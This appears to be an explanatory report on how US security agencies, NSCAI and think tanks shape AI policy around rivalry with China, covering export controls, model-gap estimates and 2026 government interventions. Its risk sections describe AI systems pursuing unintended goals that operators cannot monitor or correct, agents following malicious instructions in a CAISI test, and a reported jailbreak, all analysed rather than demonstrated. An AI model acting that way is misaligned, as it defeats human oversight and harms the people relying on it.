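# How the US National Security Establishment Sets AI Governance Priorities Around Competition with China

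## The argument for putting competition with China first

The US national security establishment consists of the government's defence, intelligence and foreign policy agencies, along with the commissions, think tanks and former officials who advise them. Since about 2018 most of its members have approached artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest with China. They expect AI to decide much of the two countries' relative power, so they ask how any AI rule would affect the American position. Beyond that they mostly disagree, including over whether to sell China advanced chips and how tightly to regulate American AI companies.

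### Agencies, a commission and two think tanks

The Department of Defense is the largest institution in the group and the main buyer of military AI. The intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, use AI to sort the information they collect, and they also try to work out what rivals can do with AI. The National Security Council, the president's foreign and defence policy staff, coordinates the agencies. A less obvious member is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small office that licenses exports of sensitive technology, including advanced chips.

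The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) did more than any other body to turn a general worry about China into a programme. Congress created it in 2018, through the annual defence bill, to recommend how the United States should advance AI for its security and defence needs. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Other members included executives from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell computing to the government. The commission published its final report, of more than 700 pages, in March 2021 and closed later that year.

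Two research centres supply much of the analysis that officials read. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), founded in 2007 by two former Pentagon officials, takes money from foundations, defence contractors, technology companies, and American and allied governments. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. That foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

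Some of the same people worked in several of these places. Work ran CNAS before he became deputy secretary and later returned as a fellow. Jason Matheny headed the intelligence agencies' research arm, founded CSET, served on the commission and joined President Biden's White House in 2021. Tarun Chhabra left CSET to run technology policy at Biden's National Security Council. These moves help explain how quickly the commission's reasoning became widely accepted in Washington.

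### The commission's case

*A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of NSCAI's final report, contains the core of the argument. It begins with power, calling AI "a new pillar of strategic competition" that also intensifies competition in the older pillars, since the country with the most productive economy will be best placed to lead. The chapter supports this largely by citing Chinese government plans, which it says reflect a view that AI will reshape military and economic competition over the coming decades. The plans are decent evidence of Chinese intentions but weaker evidence that the view is correct.

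The argument also depends on timing. The leading indexes still ranked the United States ahead in 2021, but NSCAI judged that the gap was closing and that China had "a reasonable chance of overtaking" it within a decade as the main centre of AI innovation. The commissioners cited Chinese advances in language processing and facial recognition, many respected papers, heavy venture investment and Chinese companies' 5G networks abroad. This evidence predates ChatGPT by 20 months, and much of it concerns money, papers and related industries more than the quality of AI systems.

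Each point makes China a security problem only when combined with a claim about its government, since a democratic ally with the same laboratories would be a commercial rival. The commissioners said openly that Chinese progress concerned them on security grounds only because a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests leads the country.

The commissioners then argued that Washington had to organise to win and had not done so. No White House office could settle disputes between security, economic and scientific priorities. Federal research spending had fallen from a peak above 2 percent of GDP to 0.7 percent in 2018, and the government had tightened visas for skilled workers while speaking of a global competition for talent. They proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, with a national strategy to win talent, promote American innovation,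 protect American advantages and lead a favourable international order. They denied wanting a state-directed economy or an American copy of "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies into defence work.

The commission also wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning that they would have the data, computing power and trained people to use AI routinely. It proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It called for more visas for skilled immigrants, a new academy to train digital civil servants, and a two-generation lead over China in chip manufacturing, protected by allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Its report also covered biological and cyber threats, autonomous weapons and civil liberties.

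NSCAI proposed "targeted disentanglement" from China rather than a full break. It wanted to separate the two countries in sectors critical to security but leave joint research and most technology trade alone. It warned that cutting ties between the two countries' researchers and companies could hurt Americans. The commissioners also wanted a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology.

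The government carried out only part of the programme. Congress approved about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry in 2022, and BIS began restricting chip sales to China the same year. Research funding fell far short of the target, and Biden's White House never set up the council.

### What the Chinese military is trying to buy

In 2021 the commission could say little in public about what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were doing with AI. The best open evidence now comes from CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published for Chinese companies in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement notices, translated them with a model, and then read a large subset,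 checking the Chinese originals. This first study covers command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves robots and vehicles for later.

The requests cover every domain of war. One was for simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft over more than 200 miles. Many concerned finding submarines by sound or tracking satellites, where the United States has an advantage that the PLA would need to reduce in a war over Taiwan. Others were for systems to help commanders make decisions, which Probasco and colleagues connect with the PLA's low confidence in its own officers. The requests also included a searchable library of faked video and audio in at least ten languages, and portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests a military trying many things to see what works.

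For the commission's premise, this is strong evidence of intent but weak evidence of capability. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any request led to a working system that the PLA adopted. They saw no classified documents, found no requests for major weapons, and did not count requests by task, so "emphasis" reflects their own reading of the requests. Outsiders cannot easily check that reading because the notices are no longer online and they withheld references to individual documents. The US military and others also pursue many of the same applications, such as picking out ships in satellite images. A companion study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 contract awards from the same two years and found that state-owned enterprises and research institutions with old ties to the PLA still lead the field. This is some evidence against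 the view that the PLA draws freely on every technology company in China.

The wish list also departs from the habit of treating the best model as the goal of the competition. The authors accept that China trails in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, but warn that this lag does not guarantee the US military an advantage in using AI.

### How far behind China is

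More than half of the decade the commission described has passed, and China has not overtaken the United States in AI. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

A US government test produced a similar result. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) used a method from school examinations that gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score, and bases the chance of success on the difference between the two. The method put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind, based on results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.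 The model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means the American model's odds of success on any given task were more than ten times better. The lag looked more like two months on the tests that DeepSeek had picked for its own technical report.

That discrepancy helps in interpreting the other published figures. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall in performance at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Then the testing company Artificial Analysis changed its index, adding real software projects, scientific tasks and more private questions. On the old version, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* shows the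 leading Chinese model, from the company Moonshot, in fourth place with 55 points. On the new one, it is twelfth with 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. Those are the December scores given in 祁's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (2026), by a Chinese AI entrepreneur who thinks the harder index is fairer because it tests long, self-directed work. The published gap therefore grew from about 3 percent to 28 percent within two months, and much of that change came from the choice of test. Estimates of the gap in months are steadier, with most of those from 2026 between six and nine.

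Such a lead matters more if AI speeds up the development of better AI, because a few months could then grow into a much larger advantage. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025, probably in large part because the company uses AI in its own research. METR attaches wide uncertainty to the figure. If it holds up, the commission has more reason to worry about who is ahead, though for now the advantage would be America's.

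### Is it a race?

The US and China are in an AI race only if both want to reach the same goal, and analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have argued that China is pursuing different ones. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, titled his Foreign Affairs essay on the subject "The Myth of the AI Race". A fair amount of evidence supports the Brookings analysts. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for spreading AI through industry and public services, but no date for building a machine more capable than people. The German broadcaster DW (2026) describes Chinese companies releasing dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the frontier.

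Ding raises a related objection in *China's AI Implementation Gap*. He argues that with a technology as general as AI, the advantage goes to the country that spreads it through the whole economy, and that too much of the debate about China is about who invents first. He expected China to do badly at spreading AI, citing its slow adoption of earlier information technology and a shortage of skills. If Ding is right, the commission was measuring the wrong thing when it asked who would be the leading centre of innovation. The two countries would still be competing, but over the use of AI in factories, hospitals and army units, where a lead of eight months in models may count for little.

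Those who keep the word "race" reply that China appears to care about reaching the frontier. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the White House said the company had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from American laboratories. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, concluded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that China is "exploiting every avenue available" to keep its lag at six to eight months. Two countries can also be rivals without having the same goals for AI. The PLA can want AI for sinking submarines while Chinese ministries want it for running hospitals.

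The argument that China has different goals seems right about Chinese civilian policy, and about the danger of assuming that Beijing shares the ambitions of American laboratories. It is a much weaker response to the military premise, which is based on procurement and would hold even if no one in China cared about reaching superhuman AI first.

### From competition to "regulation would hand China the lead"

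The commission argued for more government, but people in later debates have often used the same premises to argue for less. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that one peril of regulation was slowing American industry so much that China or someone else got ahead. Toner, Xiao and Ding quoted this warning at the start of their reply, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), which is still the best-known objection from within the establishment. Helen Toner worked at CSET, and Jeffrey Ding is the scholar of diffusion cited above.

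They argued that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended heavily on American research and technology, and that Chinese developers already worked under far more restrictive political and regulatory conditions than their American rivals. They doubted that new rules would slow American innovation. Even if the rules did, they argued, China was in no position to surge ahead, and they concluded that lawmakers could regulate from a position of strength.

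The first claim has held up less well than the others. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close enough to the American frontier to shock markets, and an essay in American Affairs cites this as proof that Americans had underrated China. The essay doesn't reply directly to Toner and her co-authors, but it undercuts the confidence of their title. The dependence they described has continued in a new form. Chinese laboratories have been accused of large-scale distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. 祁 reports that Anthropic said in February 2026 that groups linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, but that the companies have not confirmed the details. Chinese developers also still answer to a demanding state, although *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer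 and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Beijing has swung between control and growth as its view of its technological and economic strength has changed.

The central prediction is untested because Washington never imposed the kind of rules that Altman warned about. China advanced between 2023 and mid-2026 while American developers faced no federal licensing regime, so such rules cannot have caused its gains. Regulation could still do harm, but this period shows that other factors, including chips and distillation, change the gap.

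The slogan also doesn't specify how much of the lead a delay would use up. If the lead is six to nine months, a safety test that delays a release by three weeks would use up little of it, while a two-year halt could use up all of it and put China ahead. Even this comparison assumes that China would keep its pace while America slowed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that some Chinese capability is homegrown and some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. For them, the useful question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. To the extent that China is following those companies, it would slow down too.

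### Chip export controls as the worked example

Export controls are the clearest example of a policy that came from the competition argument, and they involve a great deal of regulation. The case for them starts with the American lead in computing power, which is much wider than the lead in models. Kahl, in Foreign Affairs, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent. Training and running advanced AI takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best of them. Withholding chips therefore looks like a way to hold back Chinese AI without slowing American AI.

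BIS introduced the first broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023, when it extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip sales and controlled the export of some models' trained parameters. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

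Policy then loosened for a while. In November 2025 Washington suspended for a year a rule extending export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and in exchange China suspended new controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers. The resulting rule took effect in January. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS would review licences case by case, and chips passing through the United States for mandatory testing would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the sales in the bureau's announcement, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

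Advocates of selling chips to China also argue from competition, since they want Chinese developers to keep building with American hardware. Probasco and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they found the PLA asking for Nvidia and AMD chips and for DeepSeek models trained on American hardware. CSET made the case for restrictions in April with *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). Both camps see China as the rival, but they disagree about whether chip sales do more to keep it dependent or to make it capable.

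The controls have also had gaps. After the Diffusion Rule lapsed, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia needed a licence, and Quartz (2026) reported concern that Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's top chips through such subsidiaries. BIS issued guidance in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A larger gap remained, because a Chinese laboratory could rent time on chips in a foreign data centre without owning them or bringing them into China.

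The November 2026 rule covers rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will serve a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand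 and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned users, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations knew of no earlier BIS rule that had come from outside the bureau. The rule came amid a cabinet quarrel, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to stop Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The trade truce influenced even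 the policy most closely tied to competition with China.

The effect of the export controls on Chinese AI is hard to isolate. McGuire sees Kimi K3 as a sign that they are working, since it runs almost entirely on American-designed chips and China is becoming more reliant on American technology. 祁 says Chinese companies got close to the frontier with far less computing power by using more efficient designs, but expects the shortage to hurt more now that training requires models to practise long tasks repeatedly. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. The remote-access rule is too new to have affected any of these figures. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain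 a licence if they want to continue.

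## Misuse, accidents and loss of control as security problems

NSCAI worried about how adversaries could exploit AI, as well as about losing the technology competition. The first chapter of its final report, in the part titled *Defending America in the AI Era*, lists five AI threats that the United States already faced or soon would. Adversaries could use AI to spread propaganda tailored to individuals, to track and coerce Americans through their personal data, and to make cyberattacks faster and harder to detect. They could also tamper with American AI systems or apply AI to biotechnology, perhaps to engineer a deadlier pathogen.

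The commissioners wanted to meet these threats largely through existing agencies. They proposed a 24-hour centre against foreign propaganda under the Director of National Intelligence, AI-based defences for government networks, teams that would try to break the government's own AI systems, and a broader National Biodefense Strategy. In a footnote, they defined a threat as an adversary's capability paired with a vulnerability that can cause harm. By that definition, a failure that involves no adversary isn't a threat. The chapter's web edition contains nothing about general-purpose AI escaping human control.

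The commission expected AI to fail sometimes. In its *Draft Final Report*, circulated in January 2021, it called some current systems "narrow and brittle" and warned that badly designed autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict. It wanted rigorous testing, but it also argued that delay was risky because a later generation might have to fight a modern adversary with old equipment.

The dangers security analysts now discuss fall into four groups. The most familiar is an adversary's military use of AI. Misuse occurs when states, criminals or terrorists deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack. An accident occurs when a system fails without anyone intending harm. Loss of control means a system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it.

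*AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, a July 2021 CSET paper by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, describes three kinds of failure. A system may malfunction in unfamiliar conditions, it may pursue a goal subtly different from the one its designers intended, or its operators may be unable to monitor and correct it. Arnold and Toner wanted government and industry to share information about accidents and near misses, and they also wanted more safety research, better testing and work with other countries. A system that pursues the wrong goal while its operators cannot correct it is already close to loss of control, so accidents and loss of control differ partly in scale.

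### Where catastrophes could start

A US government-commissioned report warned in 2024 that AI could cause human extinction through weaponisation and loss of control, according to Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wanted defence officials to concentrate on smaller, nearer-term risks. They distinguished catastrophic from existential risks by how well states could respond. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and at first overwhelms it, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

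The distinction made AI risk easier for the establishment to accept. Drexel and Withers pointed out that many AI catastrophes would be versions of things the government already feared, such as nuclear escalation, a biological attack or a financial meltdown. They traced the risk to four sources:

- new capabilities, including ones that developers did not expect;
- technical failures, among which they listed loss of control;
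- the use of AI inside complex systems, where operators may trust it too much or lose their own skills;
- the conditions of development, including competitive pressure and weak safety cultures.

They recommended that officials and companies use the two risk terms precisely, that agencies study AI in high-risk fields such as finance and nuclear command, and that the government support better testing of general-purpose models. They also wanted Washington to prepare for AI catastrophes abroad and work with allies to prevent them.

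Their most contestable claim is that AI catastrophes are especially likely to originate in China. They cited Beijing's push to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of information about accidents. These are good reasons to expect China to handle an accident badly, but weaker evidence of where the first serious accident would happen, since some dangers depend on how capable a system is and the most capable systems are American.

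In *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, April 2025), Drexel argued that many of the hardest AI problems call for cooperation between the United States and China, but that China's diplomatic intransigence leaves little prospect of it. He also thought that two closely matched rivals would probably race to the bottom on safety and other norms. He therefore wanted the United States to extend its lead in computing power, data, talent and institutions as far as it could.

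This turns the competition argument into a safety argument, but the argument holds only if the lead is large enough to relieve the pressure to cut corners. China's models are about six to nine months behind, so it isn't obvious that American companies feel much relief. Trying to widen the lead could also add to the competitive pressure that Drexel and Withers had listed a year earlier as a source of catastrophe.

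Drexel still supported diplomacy. His recommendations, as listed by CNAS, include continued efforts on military AI, nuclear command and control and, "more discreetly", AI safety. He also proposed a presidential council on AI, a political declaration on AI in biotechnology, and a fund with partner democracies to match 15 percent of China's estimated spending on technology for authoritarian control. But he wanted Washington to talk less in public about AI's risks and more about its promise, because he feared that American caution was pushing developing countries towards China.

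### Managing risk at home, and Chinese models abroad

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), CNAS's next report on the subject, Egan, Michaels and Withers wrote mostly about American companies. They began with the government's dependence on a technology that it did not build and does not fully understand. Private companies own almost 94 percent of American AI computing power. The technology was also advancing faster than policy. GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take people five minutes, and two and a half years later GPT-5 could complete tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes. Waiting for complete evidence may therefore mean acting too late, but officials who act earlier must rely on projections.

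Egan and colleagues proposed managing this with three capacities. To anticipate what is coming, they wanted an adequately funded CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risk, Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and the White House to draw up a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed. To change policy quickly, they proposed contingency plans, regular reports to Congress, and a working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. To respond to incidents, they proposed joint exercises with companies, reviews after each incident, and discussions of good practice with other countries, including adversaries.

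They named loss of control among the dangers, and their proposals would apply to it as well as to misuse. But they still justified the proposals by American leadership, arguing that a disaster could set back AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power, so good risk management would help the United States stay ahead. This argument is persuasive for measures that cause little delay, but it is much less helpful for judging a measure that would prevent a disaster but also slow American companies considerably.

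CNAS's *Red Lines* (June 2026) moved the focus back to China. It concerns at least seven Chinese developers that offer advanced models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. CNAS therefore distinguishes Beijing's own use of these models from the risks of their spread, which exist "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". These risks include criminal misuse, hidden security flaws and foreign dependence on Chinese technology.

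The CNAS report's best contribution is its focus on what Chinese models can do rather than how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if a better American one exists. CNAS judged that Chinese systems could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, and cited a CAISI test from September 2025 in which DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The test covered older DeepSeek models. CNAS accepts that a capable open-weight model from any country would pose some of the same danger if it lacked good safeguards, but it attributes the most significant risks to the Chinese political system.

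Its six recommendations are mild given how alarming its diagnosis is, and none would ban Chinese models. The Commerce Department would assess Chinese models within 72 hours of release, report twice a year on China's AI industry and set testing practices for cloud companies that host untrusted models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would issue warnings, the Energy Department would run classified tests, and the State Department would hold monthly meetings with close allies.

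### Why loss of control has no natural home

Cyber and biological misuse fit how security agencies already work. CISA warns companies about cyberattacks, the FBI investigates them, and the National Security Agency (NSA) protects classified networks. The government has a biodefence strategy and long experience of watching foreign weapons programmes. AI may make an attack easier or quicker, but officials can still collect intelligence, look for the attacker, impose sanctions and prosecute.

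These tools are of little use if the danger comes from the AI system itself, because Washington cannot send a model a warning as it could a foreign government. The early evidence would probably appear in a company's private tests, and the company's engineers would be the first able to respond. Officials would then have to judge whether strange behaviour was a minor fault or a sign of something worse, even though the companies understand the subject better than they do.

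In September 2025, participants in a forum at the US Capitol were still working on basic questions about AI risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), they discussed which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous, and which precautions would be worth taking whatever happened. They treated misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities and possible loss of control together as national security risks. But no agency has responsibility for these risks comparable to the NSA's responsibility for codes.

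One objection to the establishment's whole approach is that officials who think of danger as foreign may overlook the risks of American systems. Those systems are the most advanced in the world, so they are the most likely to show a new dangerous capability first. NSCAI's definition of a threat and the claim that catastrophes are more likely to come from China both encourage this mistake.

CNAS replies that the bias runs the other way, because the most rigorous research and the most consequential regulation have "focused almost exclusively on American developers". By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late. The complaint about testing seems fair. But neglecting Chinese models does not make American ones safer, and American companies run many of the tests on their own models. The objection is better judged by what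 officials did when American systems alarmed them, which happened twice in 2026.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June 2026, the day that CNAS published *Red Lines*, the Commerce Department restricted two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them only three days earlier, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon and concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

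Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The fullest account of the jailbreak's origin is in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) by Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer who once ran CNAS's technology programme. He writes that Amazon researchers reportedly found it and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon checked the finding before the government acted.

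Anthropic disputed the technique's importance. The company had seen a demonstration in which it exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could identify them without any jailbreak. It added that its staff, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before release without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic is an interested party, and no public evidence settles the dispute. The company suspected that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a rule against any model with a known jailbreak would eventually prohibit every model.

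The administration had seemed unlikely to issue such an order. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which Rasser cites as evidence that the administration opposes AI regulation. The government instead based the shutdown on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. Lawyers disagree about whether these rules cover a foreigner who uses a model on an American server, because the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

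The controls lasted less than three weeks. Rasser says public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days after the order, but *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access to the models began returning on 1 July.

The episode counts against the strongest version of the objection, since officials did see a danger in an American system. It also shows that their tools fitted that danger poorly. If a jailbreak helps people attack computers, an American criminal can use it just as a foreign one can, yet the order applied only to foreigners. Americans also lost access because Anthropic had no other way to comply.

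Rasser concedes that personal animosity may have played a part, because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. But his main criticism is that even if the technical case was sound, the government had no trusted way to check it and no remedy milder than a shutdown. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers, adequate funding and protection against capture by industry. He responds to fears that companies would control such an agency by arguing that one company's unverified claim had just led to the shutdown of another's product.

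### The request to pause cryptography research

The second case began more quietly during the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. Drexel and Withers wrote in 2024 that current AI did not significantly change catastrophic risk in any one domain, but about two years later this was no longer true of cybersecurity.

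On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA urged the owners of classified and military networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported for The Record. This encryption, also called post-quantum cryptography, uses different mathematics that should withstand future quantum computers.

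The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency asked the companies to stop, then confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with it. Unlike the June letter, the request was private, and its exact terms are still not public.

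In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They would also move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The statement neither confirmed nor announced a pause.

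The following day, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Its anonymous sources said Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

One reason for the request was that intelligence officials feared Chinese spies could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption themselves, according to VandeHei. But in their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also argues that telling AI companies to stop such research is unwise and won't work.

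Both arguments have some merit. A pause leaves less for spies to steal, but it doesn't stop Chinese researchers from making discoveries themselves. If the general lag of six to nine months also holds in mathematics, they might reach similar results around the middle of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI could have moved their own systems to new encryption by then, but organisations that still plan to take several years would be exposed. The pause is therefore useful mainly if those organisations also change their encryption much faster.

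As in June, officials were willing to slow American companies over a cyber capability that foreigners might obtain. Neither case involved a model acting outside human direction, so they don't show how officials would respond to a loss of control. The cryptography request also fell within the NSA's oldest area of expertise. OpenAI's Sam Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" and accepted that the government should decide how such work is done and who sees it.

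The NSA may have gone further than these two cases suggest. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He doesn't name the models or give the reasons. If he is right, the United States already has a form of advance review for frontier models, but outsiders cannot tell what standard a model must meet.

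The agency is now considering rules for cryptography research. According to The Jerusalem Post, the rules could require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Seeing them first would help the NSA protect American networks, but it also breaks foreign codes and could have reasons to keep a weakness secret. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them. They would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

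## Limits on the government's own use of AI

The June shutdown and the cryptography request both limited what companies could do. The armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI, and presidents have issued two very different sets of rules for that use since NSCAI made its proposals in 2021.

### What the commission would rule out

NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of its final report, gives several reasons. Countries had discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could check compliance without inspecting the code in other countries' weapons, which few governments would allow. Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a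 treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. If allies joined while the United States stayed out, their forces would find it harder to fight together.

Verification is the most serious of these problems. The lack of an agreed definition is less of an obstacle than the commissioners suggested, because the Pentagon has used its own definition since 2012.

Human rights and arms control groups doubt that fully autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. In the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*, Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots predicted "grave violations of international law". The commissioners thought the weapons could comply if engineers designed and tested them properly and a human authorised their use. In their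 view, once a commander had authorised an attack on a group of targets, the weapon could complete the remaining steps itself, with more frequent human checks in a city than underwater or in space.

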